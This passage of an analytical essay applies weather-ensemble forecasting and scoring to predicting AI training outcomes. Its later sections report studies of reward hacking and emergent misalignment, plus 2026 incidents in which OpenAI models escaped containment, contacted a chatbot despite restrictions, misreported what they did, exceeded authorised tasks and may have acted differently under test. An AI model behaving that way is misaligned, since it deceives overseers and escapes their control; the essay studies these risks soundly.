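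High similarity scores don't guarantee similar behaviour on unusual inputs. The scores are averages over a sample of inputs, usually ordinary ones, so two networks can agree on the whole sample and still treat a different kind of input in unrelated ways. Even if a sample of a thousand included one unusual input, it would have little effect on neighbour overlap.

Two networks can get a high CKA score even if their representations differ within the sample. Suppose they share a feature with a standard deviation of 10, and each also has a private feature with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to the other network's. The private features have a hundredth of the variance of the shared one, and CKA uses sums of squared variances, so they lower the score by only about one part in ten thousand, to 0.9999. The networks will agree on ordinary questions if the answers depend on the shared feature,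 but if the answer to some rare request depends on the private feature, one network's response won't help predict the other's.

Models can also represent a problem similarly but use those representations differently in later layers to solve it. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that the similarity between language models is concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

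## Ensemble forecasting and what AI developers could take from it

A finding about one trained model may not hold for the next model trained with the same recipe, so a forecast about a future model usually has to be a probability. Weather centres have routinely made probability forecasts since 1992 using a *forecast ensemble*, a set of simulations that start from slightly different states or use slightly different versions of the forecasting model. The spread of the simulations' results serves as the probability forecast.

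### How a weather centre makes an ensemble forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was one of the first two centres to do this. According to *Medium Range Ensemble*, a page of its user guide, the current ensemble has 51 members, each a simulation of the global atmosphere on a grid with points about 9 kilometres apart. ECMWF runs all 51 twice a day, to fifteen days ahead.

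The members need different starting states because nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere. ECMWF estimates it from observations, then makes 50 alternative estimates by adding random noise to the observations, in proportion to their likely errors. Tests showed that these alternatives don't capture all the uncertainty. ECMWF therefore also calculates which small disturbances would grow fastest over the next 48 hours, mixes them at random and adds them to the starting states (ECMWF, *IFS Documentation*, 2026).

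Purely random disturbances would be simpler, but the model's state consists of about a billion numbers, and 50 random disturbances could easily miss the few directions in which errors grow quickly. The simulations would then stay close together even when the weather was very uncertain, and a forecaster could wrongly take their agreement as a sign that the forecast was reliable.

ECMWF also varies the model's physics. The model can't represent anything much smaller than its grid cells, such as a single cloud, so it uses approximate formulas for the effects of small processes. In each simulation, ECMWF randomly varies 27 uncertain elements of these formulas. The first ensembles didn't vary the physics, because their designers believed errors in the starting state mattered most.

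One member, the control, has neither kind of disturbance. On average it is more accurate than any of the other 50, but by itself it provides no measure of uncertainty. The probabilities come from the whole set. If 15 of the 50 disturbed simulations have heavy rain in a town on Thursday, the raw probability of heavy rain there is 30%.

A raw probability can be wrong if the model has a bias, such as predicting too much rain. ECMWF therefore runs smaller ensembles of the same model for dates in the past twenty years. These *re-forecasts* show what weather the model normally produces, and forecasters use them to correct the current forecast.

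### Scoring the probabilities

A single forecast of 30% can't be proved right or wrong. Forecasters call an ensemble *reliable* if events it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

In a reliable ensemble, the real weather looks like one more member. Suppose the M members and the real outcome are independent draws from one distribution with variance s². The average of the members then has variance s²/M and the outcome has variance s², so

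expected squared error of the ensemble average = s² × (1 + 1/M)

With 50 members, the typical error should be only 1% larger than the typical spread. If errors are usually twice as large as the spread, the ensemble is overconfident. Exchangeability also implies that the real outcome should be the highest or lowest of the 51 values about 4% of the time (2 cases in 51). Checking either property takes many forecasts, because even a perfect ensemble will sometimes miss.

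Forecasters use such comparisons to adjust the ensemble. ECMWF found signs that its ensemble's wind speeds near the ground were too high, so it narrowed the random variation in one part of the physics, which reduced the spread of the winds.

The *Brier score* for yes-or-no events is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Here are five invented forecasts:

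| Day | Probability of rain | Did it rain? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Wednesday | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| Thursday | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| Friday | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

The score is 0.51/5, or about 0.10. A forecaster who said 40% every day would have been perfectly reliable, since it rained on two days out of five, but would have scored 0.24. A useful forecast must therefore distinguish wet days from dry ones as well as being reliable. A forecaster who rounded the probabilities in the table to 0 or 1 would have scored 0.20, because the rounded forecast for Wednesday would have been wrong.

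Exaggeration doesn't pay in general. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. The second term remains however good the forecaster is. If 60% of a recipe's runs acquire a skill, nobody who knows only the recipe can expect to score better than 0.24 on whether the next run will acquire it.

### Many runs of one climate model, and several models

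Over decades, the exact starting weather hardly matters. Annan and Connolley describe a pair of climate simulations that initially differed only by one part in 10¹⁵ in the pressure in one grid box. Within two months, their weather was completely different.

Climate scientists can repeat such a simulation many times under the same forcing. The average of the runs shows how the model's climate responds to the forcing, and the differences between runs show its *internal variability*, the changes that would happen by chance anyway. Drótos and Bódai's 192 runs were such an ensemble. Scientists can use an ensemble to tell whether a cold decade in a region contradicts a warming trend or is within the range of chance.

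A large ensemble of runs from one model does not show whether the model is right. Suppose 50 runs of a model give an average warming of 1.5 degrees for a region, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The standard error of that average is only about 0.07 degrees. Fifty runs of another model might give an average of 2.5 degrees with the same spread. The spread of either ensemble does not reveal this one-degree gap, and more runs would not close it.

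Disagreement of this kind is common. Annan and Connolley report that the average global temperature rose almost in proportion to the forcing in all the climate models, but how steeply it rose differed between models. Researchers therefore compare several models, or run one model with many different settings, to get some idea of model error.

*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) gives several examples in which the model mattered more than the starting state. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the American coast in 2012, ECMWF's ensemble predicted its landfall in New York very accurately, while the American weather centre's ensemble predicted that it would head out to sea. The ozone hole is a harder case because it depends on chemical reactions on the surfaces of clouds high above the poles. Models that left those reactions out could not have produced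 it from any variation of the starting state. Several such models would have agreed and all been wrong, so agreement between models is strong evidence only if they don't share their mistakes.

### Can a slightly wrong model give useful probabilities?

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argue that model error is a worse problem than chaos. A forecaster with a perfect model can deal with chaos by giving probabilities instead of a single prediction. If the model is even slightly wrong, they argue, the probabilities can be wrong too, and the forecaster has no similar remedy.

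Their example is a pond of fish. Let x be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. An apprentice forecaster believes that x changes each week to

4x(1 − x)

but it really changes to

0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5) × x(1 − 2x² + x³)

The two formulas' results for one week ahead never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues started 1,024 slightly different ponds and followed them under both formulas. The two distributions still overlapped fairly well after four weeks, but after eight weeks they had almost nothing in common, so the apprentice gave high probabilities to things that didn't happen and low ones to what did. Frigg and colleagues repeated this from 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. At eight weeks, the apprentice's probabilities were about right in only a quarter of the cases, and almost half were as misleading as in the first example.

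Even the four-week forecasts were dangerous to rely on. In the story, the apprentice opens a casino and uses them to set his odds. Nine gamblers, who know no more than he does, each bet a tenth of their money every round on outcomes whose odds fall within a certain range. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had at least ten times what they started with. In a second experiment, Frigg and colleagues gave the casino a million pounds and tried all 2,048 starting distributions. The casino went bankrupt within about 40 rounds every time.

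Frigg and colleagues call this the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect, and don't think it is limited to fish. They cite mathematical results about *structural stability*. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its motion intact. They conclude that forecasters should assume their models lack this property until they can show otherwise, but admit that they have no rigorous proof that probabilities generally go wrong in this way. In *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, Bradley, Frigg and colleagues draw the similar practical conclusion that varying the starting state does not help with errors in the model's structure.

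Nabergall and colleagues reply that structural stability is the wrong concept, because it concerns the shape of a system's possible paths and not the size of a forecaster's errors. A system is unstable in this sense if even one of the equations similar to its own gives paths of a different shape, even if nearly all the others give excellent forecasts. For example, astronomers predict the solar system very well although it is structurally unstable.

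They also deny that the two fish formulas are really similar. They prove that mixing a small enough amount of any function into a formula changes one week's result by no more than a chosen limit, so a small error over one week is weak evidence of similarity. They add that, in practice, small changes to weather and climate models usually don't change the results much. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022) criticises the original case as an argument by analogy, whose strength depends on how closely real models resemble the example. Frigg and Smith (2022) argue in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail.

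The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Nabergall and colleagues accept that model error sometimes ruins a forecast faster than chaos does, and even that it's the main source of growing error in weather forecasts. But they reject the claim that this makes probabilities from imperfect models useless by default, and want to examine the evidence case by case. That seems the better rule where there is a lot of evidence, as at ECMWF, which can compare its probabilities with the weather every day. A forecaster who has only tested a model over short distances should be more cautious, because the apprentice's model also passed every one-week test.

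Scaling laws are less exposed to this danger. In the pond, each week's result is the input for the next, so a small error can grow at every step. A scaling law gives a large model's loss in one step, and its errors grow only with the distance of the extrapolation, as they did with the two sets of constants for Chinchilla. The pond is more like a forecast across several generations of models, where each predicted recipe depends on the one before.

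### The same steps for training runs

An ensemble for AI training would use new random seeds instead of disturbed starting states. Developers have an advantage over weather centres, which have to estimate how uncertain their starting state is. A training program draws its random numbers from a known distribution, so new seeds give a fair sample. A small sample can still miss rare outcomes. A developer could search for them deliberately, for instance by training near the highest learning rate that works, much as ECMWF picks out fast-growing disturbances. Such runs can reveal a possible failure, but not how often it would happen under the normal recipe.

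AI developers could vary the training recipe in the way that weather forecasters vary the physics in their models. If a developer hasn't settled on the data mixture or the learning rate, the ensemble should include a grid of plausible recipes, each with several seeds and a stated probability. The probability of an event is then the share of runs in which it happens, weighted by the probability of each recipe. Suppose a skill appears in 8 of 10 runs of one recipe and 2 of 10 runs of another, and the developer is 75% sure of using the first. The forecast is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%.

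The runs in a training ensemble would be much smaller than the model the developer wants to forecast, so the developer would also have to predict how the whole distribution changes with size. This extrapolation is likely to introduce most of the model error. ECMWF has no equivalent step, because every member of its ensemble runs at the same resolution as the control.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this design in *DataDecide*. They trained language models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. To save compute, they stopped the second and third runs early at every size except the largest. They then tested how well the small models predicted which of two collections would give the better large model, as measured by accuracy averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and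 three seeds.

Comparing models with 150 million weights gave the right winner in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, against 50% for guessing. The number of training tokens in this experiment was always proportional to the number of weights, so compute grew with the square of model size, and a 150-million-weight run took about 2% of the compute of a large one.

For the same compute, eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes did no better than this ranking at one size. The ranking can't show whether one collection will overtake another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends cross, though they found it hard to separate true crossings from noise.

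Some of the wrong predictions were probably unavoidable. For some collections, the standard deviation between runs of the largest models reached 2 percentage points on most benchmarks. If the true averages for two collections differ by one point and their runs vary that much, averages over three runs each will put the collections in the wrong order about 27% of the time, and a correct prediction will then be counted as wrong.

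The probability that a small model assigned to the right answer was often a better guide than its accuracy. Using that probability raised the share of correct predictions on two programming tests from barely better than chance to about 80%, but it did not help on two mathematics tests. On BoolQ, the test of yes-or-no questions, accuracy predicted the winner noticeably better than chance only when it was measured on the full-size models themselves, partway through their training.

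The experiment did not include probability forecasts, but the 80% figure shows what they could add. A forecaster who treated every predicted winner as certain would get a Brier score of 0.20. One who gave every predicted winner an 80% chance would score 0.16, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25. A forecaster could lower the score further by giving higher probabilities to the predicted winners of pairs that were far apart compared with the noise between seeds.

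### A different kind of ensemble

Unlike weather forecasters, machine-learning researchers use "ensemble" to mean several trained networks whose outputs are combined, by averaging or by majority vote, to get one better predictor. If three networks each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. But if a developer trains a fourth network and releases it alone, the best forecast of its accuracy is still 80%.

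A forecast ensemble is meant to show how its members differ, and averaging them loses that information. If half the training runs of a recipe produce models that refuse a dangerous request and half produce models that comply, the forecast should give the next run a 50% chance of each. Combining the outputs of all the models would describe a system that nobody plans to release.

Weather forecasters now use neural networks too, which can add to the confusion. Since May 2026, ECMWF has run the second version of AIFS ENS, a machine-learning ensemble, alongside its physics-based ensemble. AIFS ENS is still a forecast ensemble, because its members represent different ways the weather could develop.

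### What AI developers lack, and what it would cost

AI developers can't afford to train many ensemble members at full scale, since a 51-member ensemble would take 51 times as much compute as the model itself. If compute grows with the square of model size, a run at a tenth of the full size uses 1% of the compute of a full run. Training five recipes with four seeds each makes twenty runs. Doing all twenty at a hundredth of the full size and again at a thirtieth would use about 2.4% in total, and adding the same twenty at a tenth would raise that to about 22%. A developer could therefore afford a good ensemble at small sizes and perhaps a few runs at a tenth.

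Full-scale ensemble members take less compute to produce if only the later stages of training are repeated. A developer can fine-tune the same large model many times with different seeds and count how often a behaviour appears. This covers only the variation from fine-tuning, and experiments with BERT showed that pretraining can add a lot more. Partial reinitialisation has the same limitation.

Developers also lack the equivalent of the equations of fluid motion. In one sense they know more than meteorologists, because the training program specifies exactly how the weights change, but the only general way to find out where it leads is to run it. A weather model can compute a fifteen-day forecast in far less than fifteen days, whereas no known simulation of a training run gives the same detail with less computation than the run itself. Developers therefore need equations for the statistics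 of a population. Scaling laws partly provide these for loss. More computing power may not be enough to predict the frequency of a harmful behaviour, because somebody first has to find a regularity that holds across model sizes, and there may not be one.

A record of scored forecasts would be easier to get, though it would take time. Suppose the true probability of each event is 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 50%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.04 on average, but the difference on a single forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.18. It takes about 84 independent forecasts before the expected advantage is twice its standard error. That is twelve weeks for a weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day, but 21 years for a developer who trains four large models a year and makes one forecast about each. Asking many questions about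 each model helps less than it seems to, because one wrong assumption can make all the answers wrong at once.

Developers could shorten the wait by copying ECMWF's re-forecasts. Whenever they change their forecasting method, they could apply the new one to existing models, using only the smaller runs as input. Others can do this with *DataDecide*, because Magnusson and colleagues are releasing the models and saved versions. The experiments took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors, which would cost about $1.6 million at an assumed price of two dollars per hour, but testing a new forecasting method on the results costs very little. Forecasters who have already seen the outcomes may adjust their methods to fit them, so developers should also write down probabilities before each new run starts. This takes almost no work, and the smaller runs they already do every week could supply most of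 the 84 forecasts.

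## Which forecasts about AI systems the argument supports

A developer who keeps a record of scored forecasts will soon find some questions much easier than others. People worried about AI safety ask about the next run, how often a fault occurs, one particular model, and models that nobody has designed yet. The argument about populations doesn't help equally with all of these.

### The next run of a known recipe

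The argument best supports forecasts of how well the next run will perform on average when researchers have already repeated its training recipe, at least for loss on ordinary text and accuracy on long, familiar tests. Forecasts of safety scores are less dependable.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, with about 1 and 7 billion weights, on each of two collections of ordinary questions and answers, using versions without any safety-related questions. They repeated each combination of model and collection with five seeds and tested the models after each of five epochs. Their harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

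Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every combination, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The widest gap was in the smaller model, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four epochs on the same data. Some of this gap comes from the measurement, because the models chose their words partly at random, as chatbots normally do. If the answers to different requests are independent, this randomness gives a score based on 440 requests a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, and the scores of five equally harmful models would typically span no more than 0.05. A gap of 0.09 therefore suggests that the seeds produced models that really differed, although it is probably also partly due to chance because it is the widest of many.

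A sixth run may also score outside the range of the first five. If all six are exchangeable, the sixth has a one in three chance of scoring highest or lowest. A forecaster who uses the range of the first five, 0.73 to 0.82, to predict the next score should therefore expect to be wrong about a third of the time.

The direction of a change can be easier to forecast than its size. Suppose the effect of some training method varies between runs along a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The chance that a run goes against the average is then

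Φ(−|m|/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the average effect is only as large as the standard deviation, about 16% of runs go the wrong way. If it is twice as large, 2.3% do, and if it is three times as large, 0.1% do.

### How often a behaviour occurs across runs

A method can have a large average effect and still fail often. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested methods of *consistency training*, which trains a model to agree with itself, for example by fine-tuning it on its own answers. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in a chosen way, applied consistency training, and measured how much the misbehaviour changed. One type of misbehaviour was *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without achieving the task's purpose, as when a model writes a program that works only on the known test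 cases.

In one method, the model produced three answers to each question in different ways, a separate model picked the best, and the first model trained on that answer. This cut reward hacking by 27.7 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation was 28.6 points. From these figures, the formula predicts that reward hacking will increase in about 17% of runs. In the experiment, it increased in roughly a fifth of the 25 runs.

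A developer might decide to use the method based on the average, but anyone planning a single run also needs to know that it has a one in five chance of making the problem worse. If five of the 25 runs got worse, the true rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 41%.

Even that interval assumes that the runs are draws from one population, but Africa and Mani used five base models with five seeds each. The bad runs might be spread evenly over the base models, or they might all come from one. In the second case, a developer should expect the method to fail nearly every time with that model and rarely with the others. The overall average and standard deviation would be the same in both cases, so to forecast a particular project, a developer needs the results for the base model it uses.

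A much more dependable method trained the model to keep its internal activity the same whether or not a prompt contained a cue for the bad behaviour. This reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by 55.2 points on average. But across all of Africa and Mani's experiments, models trained this way averaged only 28% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives about 25%, while models trained with methods based on their own answers scored about 52%. Some of the reduction in reward hacking may therefore come from models losing most of their abilities, including the ability to cheat.

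The frequency of a behaviour can also change regularly with something developers already measure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In most cases, misalignment rose along a fairly smooth curve as the loss on the harmful data fell. That loss was therefore a good guide to how badly a model would behave in general.

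Zhang and colleagues tried to break this link by training one model, with 32 billion weights, on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which the model with the lower loss behaved better. The largest such difference in behavior shrank steadily as they used more test questions, as it would if it came mostly from noise in the scores. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model at the same loss.

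Loss was not a reliable guide to the abilities of Yang and Park's models, because their pretraining data did not determine whether they learned the skill that the test required. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the loss measured how well the model had learned the harmful behaviour itself, and the test score was an average over many questions, so a forecaster can't assume that loss will be as informative about other faults.

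### Which failures a model has

A developer may know how often a model will misbehave without knowing which questions it will misbehave on. The average harmlessness scores of Zhang and colleagues' misaligned models could vary from 73 on one question to 99 on another. The researchers tried to predict these differences from the model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning, and their predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variance.

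Accounting for half the variance still leaves the typical error at √0.5, or 71%, of what it would be if the forecaster predicted the average score for every question. Accounting for a fifth leaves it at 89%. The predictor also needed the finished model's scores on some questions to predict its scores on others, so it could not have made these predictions before training.

The seed makes it harder to predict which failures a model will have than how many. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that the data recipe explained the largest share of the variation in how often models failed to refuse harmful requests, but which requests they failed to refuse depended mainly on the individual pretraining run.

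In a hypothetical example, a developer trains two models with the same recipe and tests each on the same 1,000 requests. Each model fails on 100 requests, and 70 of those are the same. The first model's failure rate accurately predicts the second's, since both are 10%. But a list of the first model's failures would miss 30 of the second's and include 30 requests that the second handles correctly. If the developer wrote a filter for each failure on the list and then retrained the model from scratch, about 30% of the new model's failures would get past the filters.

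The argument supports forecasting a particular failure only when nearly every run shares it. McCoy and colleagues' hundred models all had trouble with some kinds of misleading sentence, so a forecaster could have expected the next run to have the same weakness, but could only have guessed how severe it would be.

### Whether one particular model is safe

Regulators and the public usually want to know about a particular model, such as the one a company is about to release. For a single model, the argument supports at most a forecast of probabilities. If it is a frontier model, forecasters have to estimate those probabilities from a broader group of models than those trained with the same recipe.

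Odds are good enough for someone who faces the same risk in many separate cases. An insurer doesn't need to know which houses will burn down. But a developer copies one model to all its users, so they all receive the same draw from the population. Let q be the share of requests on which a model fails in some way, which differs from run to run, and let N be the number of requests it receives. If one model's failures on different requests are independent, the share of requests that fail has a variance of

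E[q(1 − q)]/N + Var(q)

More use reduces the first term, just as a longer test reduces the effect of luck on individual questions. It does not change the second term, the variance between runs.

Suppose that every run of one recipe produces a model that fails on one request in a thousand. With a second recipe, 99 runs in 100 produce a model that never fails in this way, and the remaining run produces one that fails on one request in ten. The average failure rate is 0.1% for both recipes. Over 100 million requests, a model from the first recipe will fail about 100,000 times. A model from the second has a 99% chance of never failing in this way and a 1% chance of failing about 10 million times. If every request went to a model from a separate run, both recipes would cause about 100,000 failures.

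Copying has an advantage, since a developer who finds the fault can repair every copy at once. But until the developer repairs it, anyone who learns to trigger the fault in one copy can trigger it in all of them.

Developers largely don't need to forecast the behaviour of a finished model, because they can test it. Unlike tomorrow's weather, a model can be examined for weeks before its release. Direct tests reveal more about one model than any statistic of its population, and in September 2026 they led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

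Population statistics are still useful for interpreting the tests. Suppose 10% of comparable runs have a certain fault, and a test detects it in four out of five models that have it, with no false alarms. A clean result lowers the probability of the fault from 10% to about 2% (0.02/0.92). If half of all comparable runs have the fault, the same result leaves a probability of about 17%, and the developer should probably test further.

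Testing also has limits. Fraser and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model five times and found that its harmfulness score varied enough to affect a researcher's conclusions. A model may also behave differently if it detects that a situation is artificial. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for the government, acknowledged that this could have influenced its results for one of OpenAI's models, as reported in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

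Tests of a finished model also come too late for problems that arise during training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A developer has to rely on a forecast to decide, before a run starts, how closely to guard it.

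### Rare outcomes

Many of the outcomes that matter most for safety may also be rare. If an outcome occurs in 1% of runs, the probability that it occurs in none of ten runs is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A developer who has trained ten models without seeing the outcome has learned very little about it.

How much does a clean record prove? If an outcome has probability p, then n runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

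(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs without the outcome | Upper bound on its probability | Chance of missing a 1% outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |

Three hundred training runs are feasible if each is short. Africa and Mani fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights in about 20 minutes on two processors, so 300 such runs would take about 100 hours on the same equipment. Even ten full training runs are not feasible for a frontier model.

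Fitting a bell curve to a few runs does not reliably solve this problem, because a small error in the estimated standard deviation can greatly change the probability of an extreme result. Suppose ten runs suggest that a dangerous score is three standard deviations above the average, which gives it a probability of about 0.13%. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs has a typical error of 24%. If the true value is 24% larger than the estimate, the dangerous score is only 2.4 standard deviations above the average, and its probability is about 0.8%, six times as high. The bell curve is also the wrong shape if the runs form two clusters, and a sample that happens to contain only runs from the safe cluster would show no sign of the other.

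Some faults are rare in a different sense, because most training runs produce them but they appear in very few conversations. A developer can test for these much more easily, since one finished model can answer millions of test questions. Three million tests without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in a million, provided that the tests resemble real use. At a rate of one in a million, a model that answers a billion requests a day would still fail a thousand times a day.

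The argument therefore gives little support to forecasts of rare differences between runs. Its third premise still holds in principle, because the frequency of a rare outcome is as stable as any other statistic of the population. But measuring that frequency would take an impractical number of runs, and a forecast of something researchers have never observed depends almost entirely on their theory of what causes it.

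### After the recipe changes

The argument's conclusion extends to training recipes that nobody has run yet, but safety forecasts have the weakest support there. The effect of a safety method may not follow a smooth curve over large changes in model size, even though loss does.

Africa and Mani repeated part of their experiment on two models with 70 billion weights. In models with 7 to 20 billion weights, the five methods based on the model's own answers had reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs, by 9.1 points on average. At 70 billion weights, none of the ten runs improved, and reward hacking rose by 23 points on average. If each run had still had an independent 58% chance of improving, the chance that none of the ten would improve was less than 1 in 5,000.

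The ten runs were not fully independent, because they covered only two base models, each with a single seed. Africa and Mani call these results exploratory. The larger models also trained at a lower learning rate and for more epochs, so size may not fully explain the result. But developers usually have to change such settings too when they apply a safety method to a larger model. A forecaster who relied on the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction. This is a model error that more seeds at the smaller sizes could not have revealed.

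The stage at which a developer applies a method can matter as much as the size of the model. Africa and Mani also studied *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in a base model with 8 billion weights, but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the instruction-trained version of the same model.

Sometimes the outcome of training depends mainly on a detail that nobody thought to report. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on harmful financial advice, then on good advice, then on harmful advice again. The results looked encouraging at first. About 40 examples of good advice returned the model to normal, and it then resisted the second round of harmful advice.

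The good answers, however, were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and harmful advice could misalign the model again. A forecaster who described the recipe as "harmful advice followed by good advice" would have left out the difference in length, which determined the result. The experiment used only one base model, so other models might be less sensitive to length.

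Fraser and colleagues also found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the data. They kept the questions in their two collections but replaced the human-written answers with answers the smaller model had generated. Fine-tuning that model on its own answers raised harmfulness far less, and with one collection the model became slightly safer after the first epoch. The forecast that fine-tuning makes models more harmful is therefore good for the human-written data they tested but doubtful for fine-tuning in general.

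Small trial runs of the new recipe can reduce this uncertainty, as with scaling laws. But if the effect changes sign from one run size to the next, a developer should treat the forecast as a guess.

### Trends across developers

Many public forecasts concern the progress of AI as a whole. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Anyone who extended that trend would have made fairly good forecasts without knowing anything about the training recipes.

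This line is steady because it tracks the best model available at each date, from any developer and any recipe, not because repeated training runs give stable results. The best score to date can't fall, however many projects fail, and unreleased models don't count. Competition also smooths the line. If four companies are each working on a model that would extend the trend, and each has an independent 20% chance of failing, the probability that all four fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A forecast that at least one will succeed is therefore very safe, even though a forecast that a particular company will succeed has a 20% chance of being wrong.

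OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the difference. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not, because the model had not met its standards for safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking first.

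Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before it had finished. But it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal could not identify in its report, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Extrapolating the rise in capability would not have predicted that the next model would be less honest about its own work.

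It is unclear from the September reports whether this was bad luck with the seed or a consequence of the recipe. OpenAI said at the time that it would investigate the cause. Nearly two months later, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't explain what went wrong with the earlier version. The release doesn't settle the question either, since the two versions may differ in both recipe and seed.

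The training recipe may have been responsible. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a model that keeps working through obstacles and one that stays within its limits. Developers influence that balance by what they reward in training, so a recipe that discouraged giving up may also have encouraged overstepping. But an individual training run could also, by chance, have produced a model that was too persistent.

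OpenAI could test whether the fault came from a bad seed or a bad recipe by repeating the later stages of training with new seeds. If only one run in five has the fault, five repeated runs will all have it only about three times in 10,000, so five faulty models would be strong evidence against bad luck in those stages. The experiment couldn't rule out bad luck in pretraining, because all five models would share the original pretraining run. A developer can fix a fault caused by a bad seed by training again, but a bad recipe will probably produce the same fault again.

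A company's earlier models are also a poor basis for forecasting a particular behaviour in its next one. The AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models for one kind of unauthorised action in simulated environments. According to Eastern Eye, the action occurred in none of the trials with GPT-5.5, 6.3% of those with GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% of those with GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from a smaller set of tests, and the GPT-6 Astra tests did not include OpenAI's usual safeguards.

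Adding the last increase again gives a forecast of about 52% for the next model, while multiplying by the last ratio gives 135%, which is impossible. Each measured percentage comes from many trials of a single model, so it doesn't show how much another run of the same recipe would have differed. OpenAI had also seen the results by the time it trained later models, which gave it a reason to change the recipe.

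### Changes of recipe as forcing

In the comparison with climate, a deliberate change to the training recipe is a forcing. OpenAI made several such changes in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its closed environment. The company paused training again in September, after the incident with the chatbot. *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (Business Standard) reports that when training resumed, the company decided to train its most capable models without any internet access until it had adequate safeguards.

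This last change could affect more than security. Models that never used the live internet in training may behave differently when they first get access to it after release. Statistics from earlier models would then be a poor guide to their behaviour online, even if average scores on ordinary tests hardly changed.

Climate scientists deal with unknown future emissions by making a separate projection for each of several scenarios. AI forecasters can likewise make a separate forecast for each training recipe, then weight the forecasts by how likely each recipe is. For example, they might estimate that the next model has a 60% chance of a certain fault under the present recipe and a 10% chance if the developer adds a particular safeguard. If there is a 20% chance that the developer adds it, the overall chance of the fault is 50%.

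A forecast about an AI system can change the outcome if the developer reads it, whereas tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on what the forecaster announces. A developer who hears of a 50% chance of a serious fault may well add the safeguard. If the announcement raises the chance of the developer doing so from 20% to 70%, the probability of the fault falls to 25%, and the published figure is wrong because the developer acted on it.

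A forecaster can sometimes allow for this. Suppose that the more alarming the forecast, the more likely the developer is to act, so that an announced probability x leads to the safeguard with probability x. The forecast is accurate if

x = 0.6(1 − x) + 0.1x

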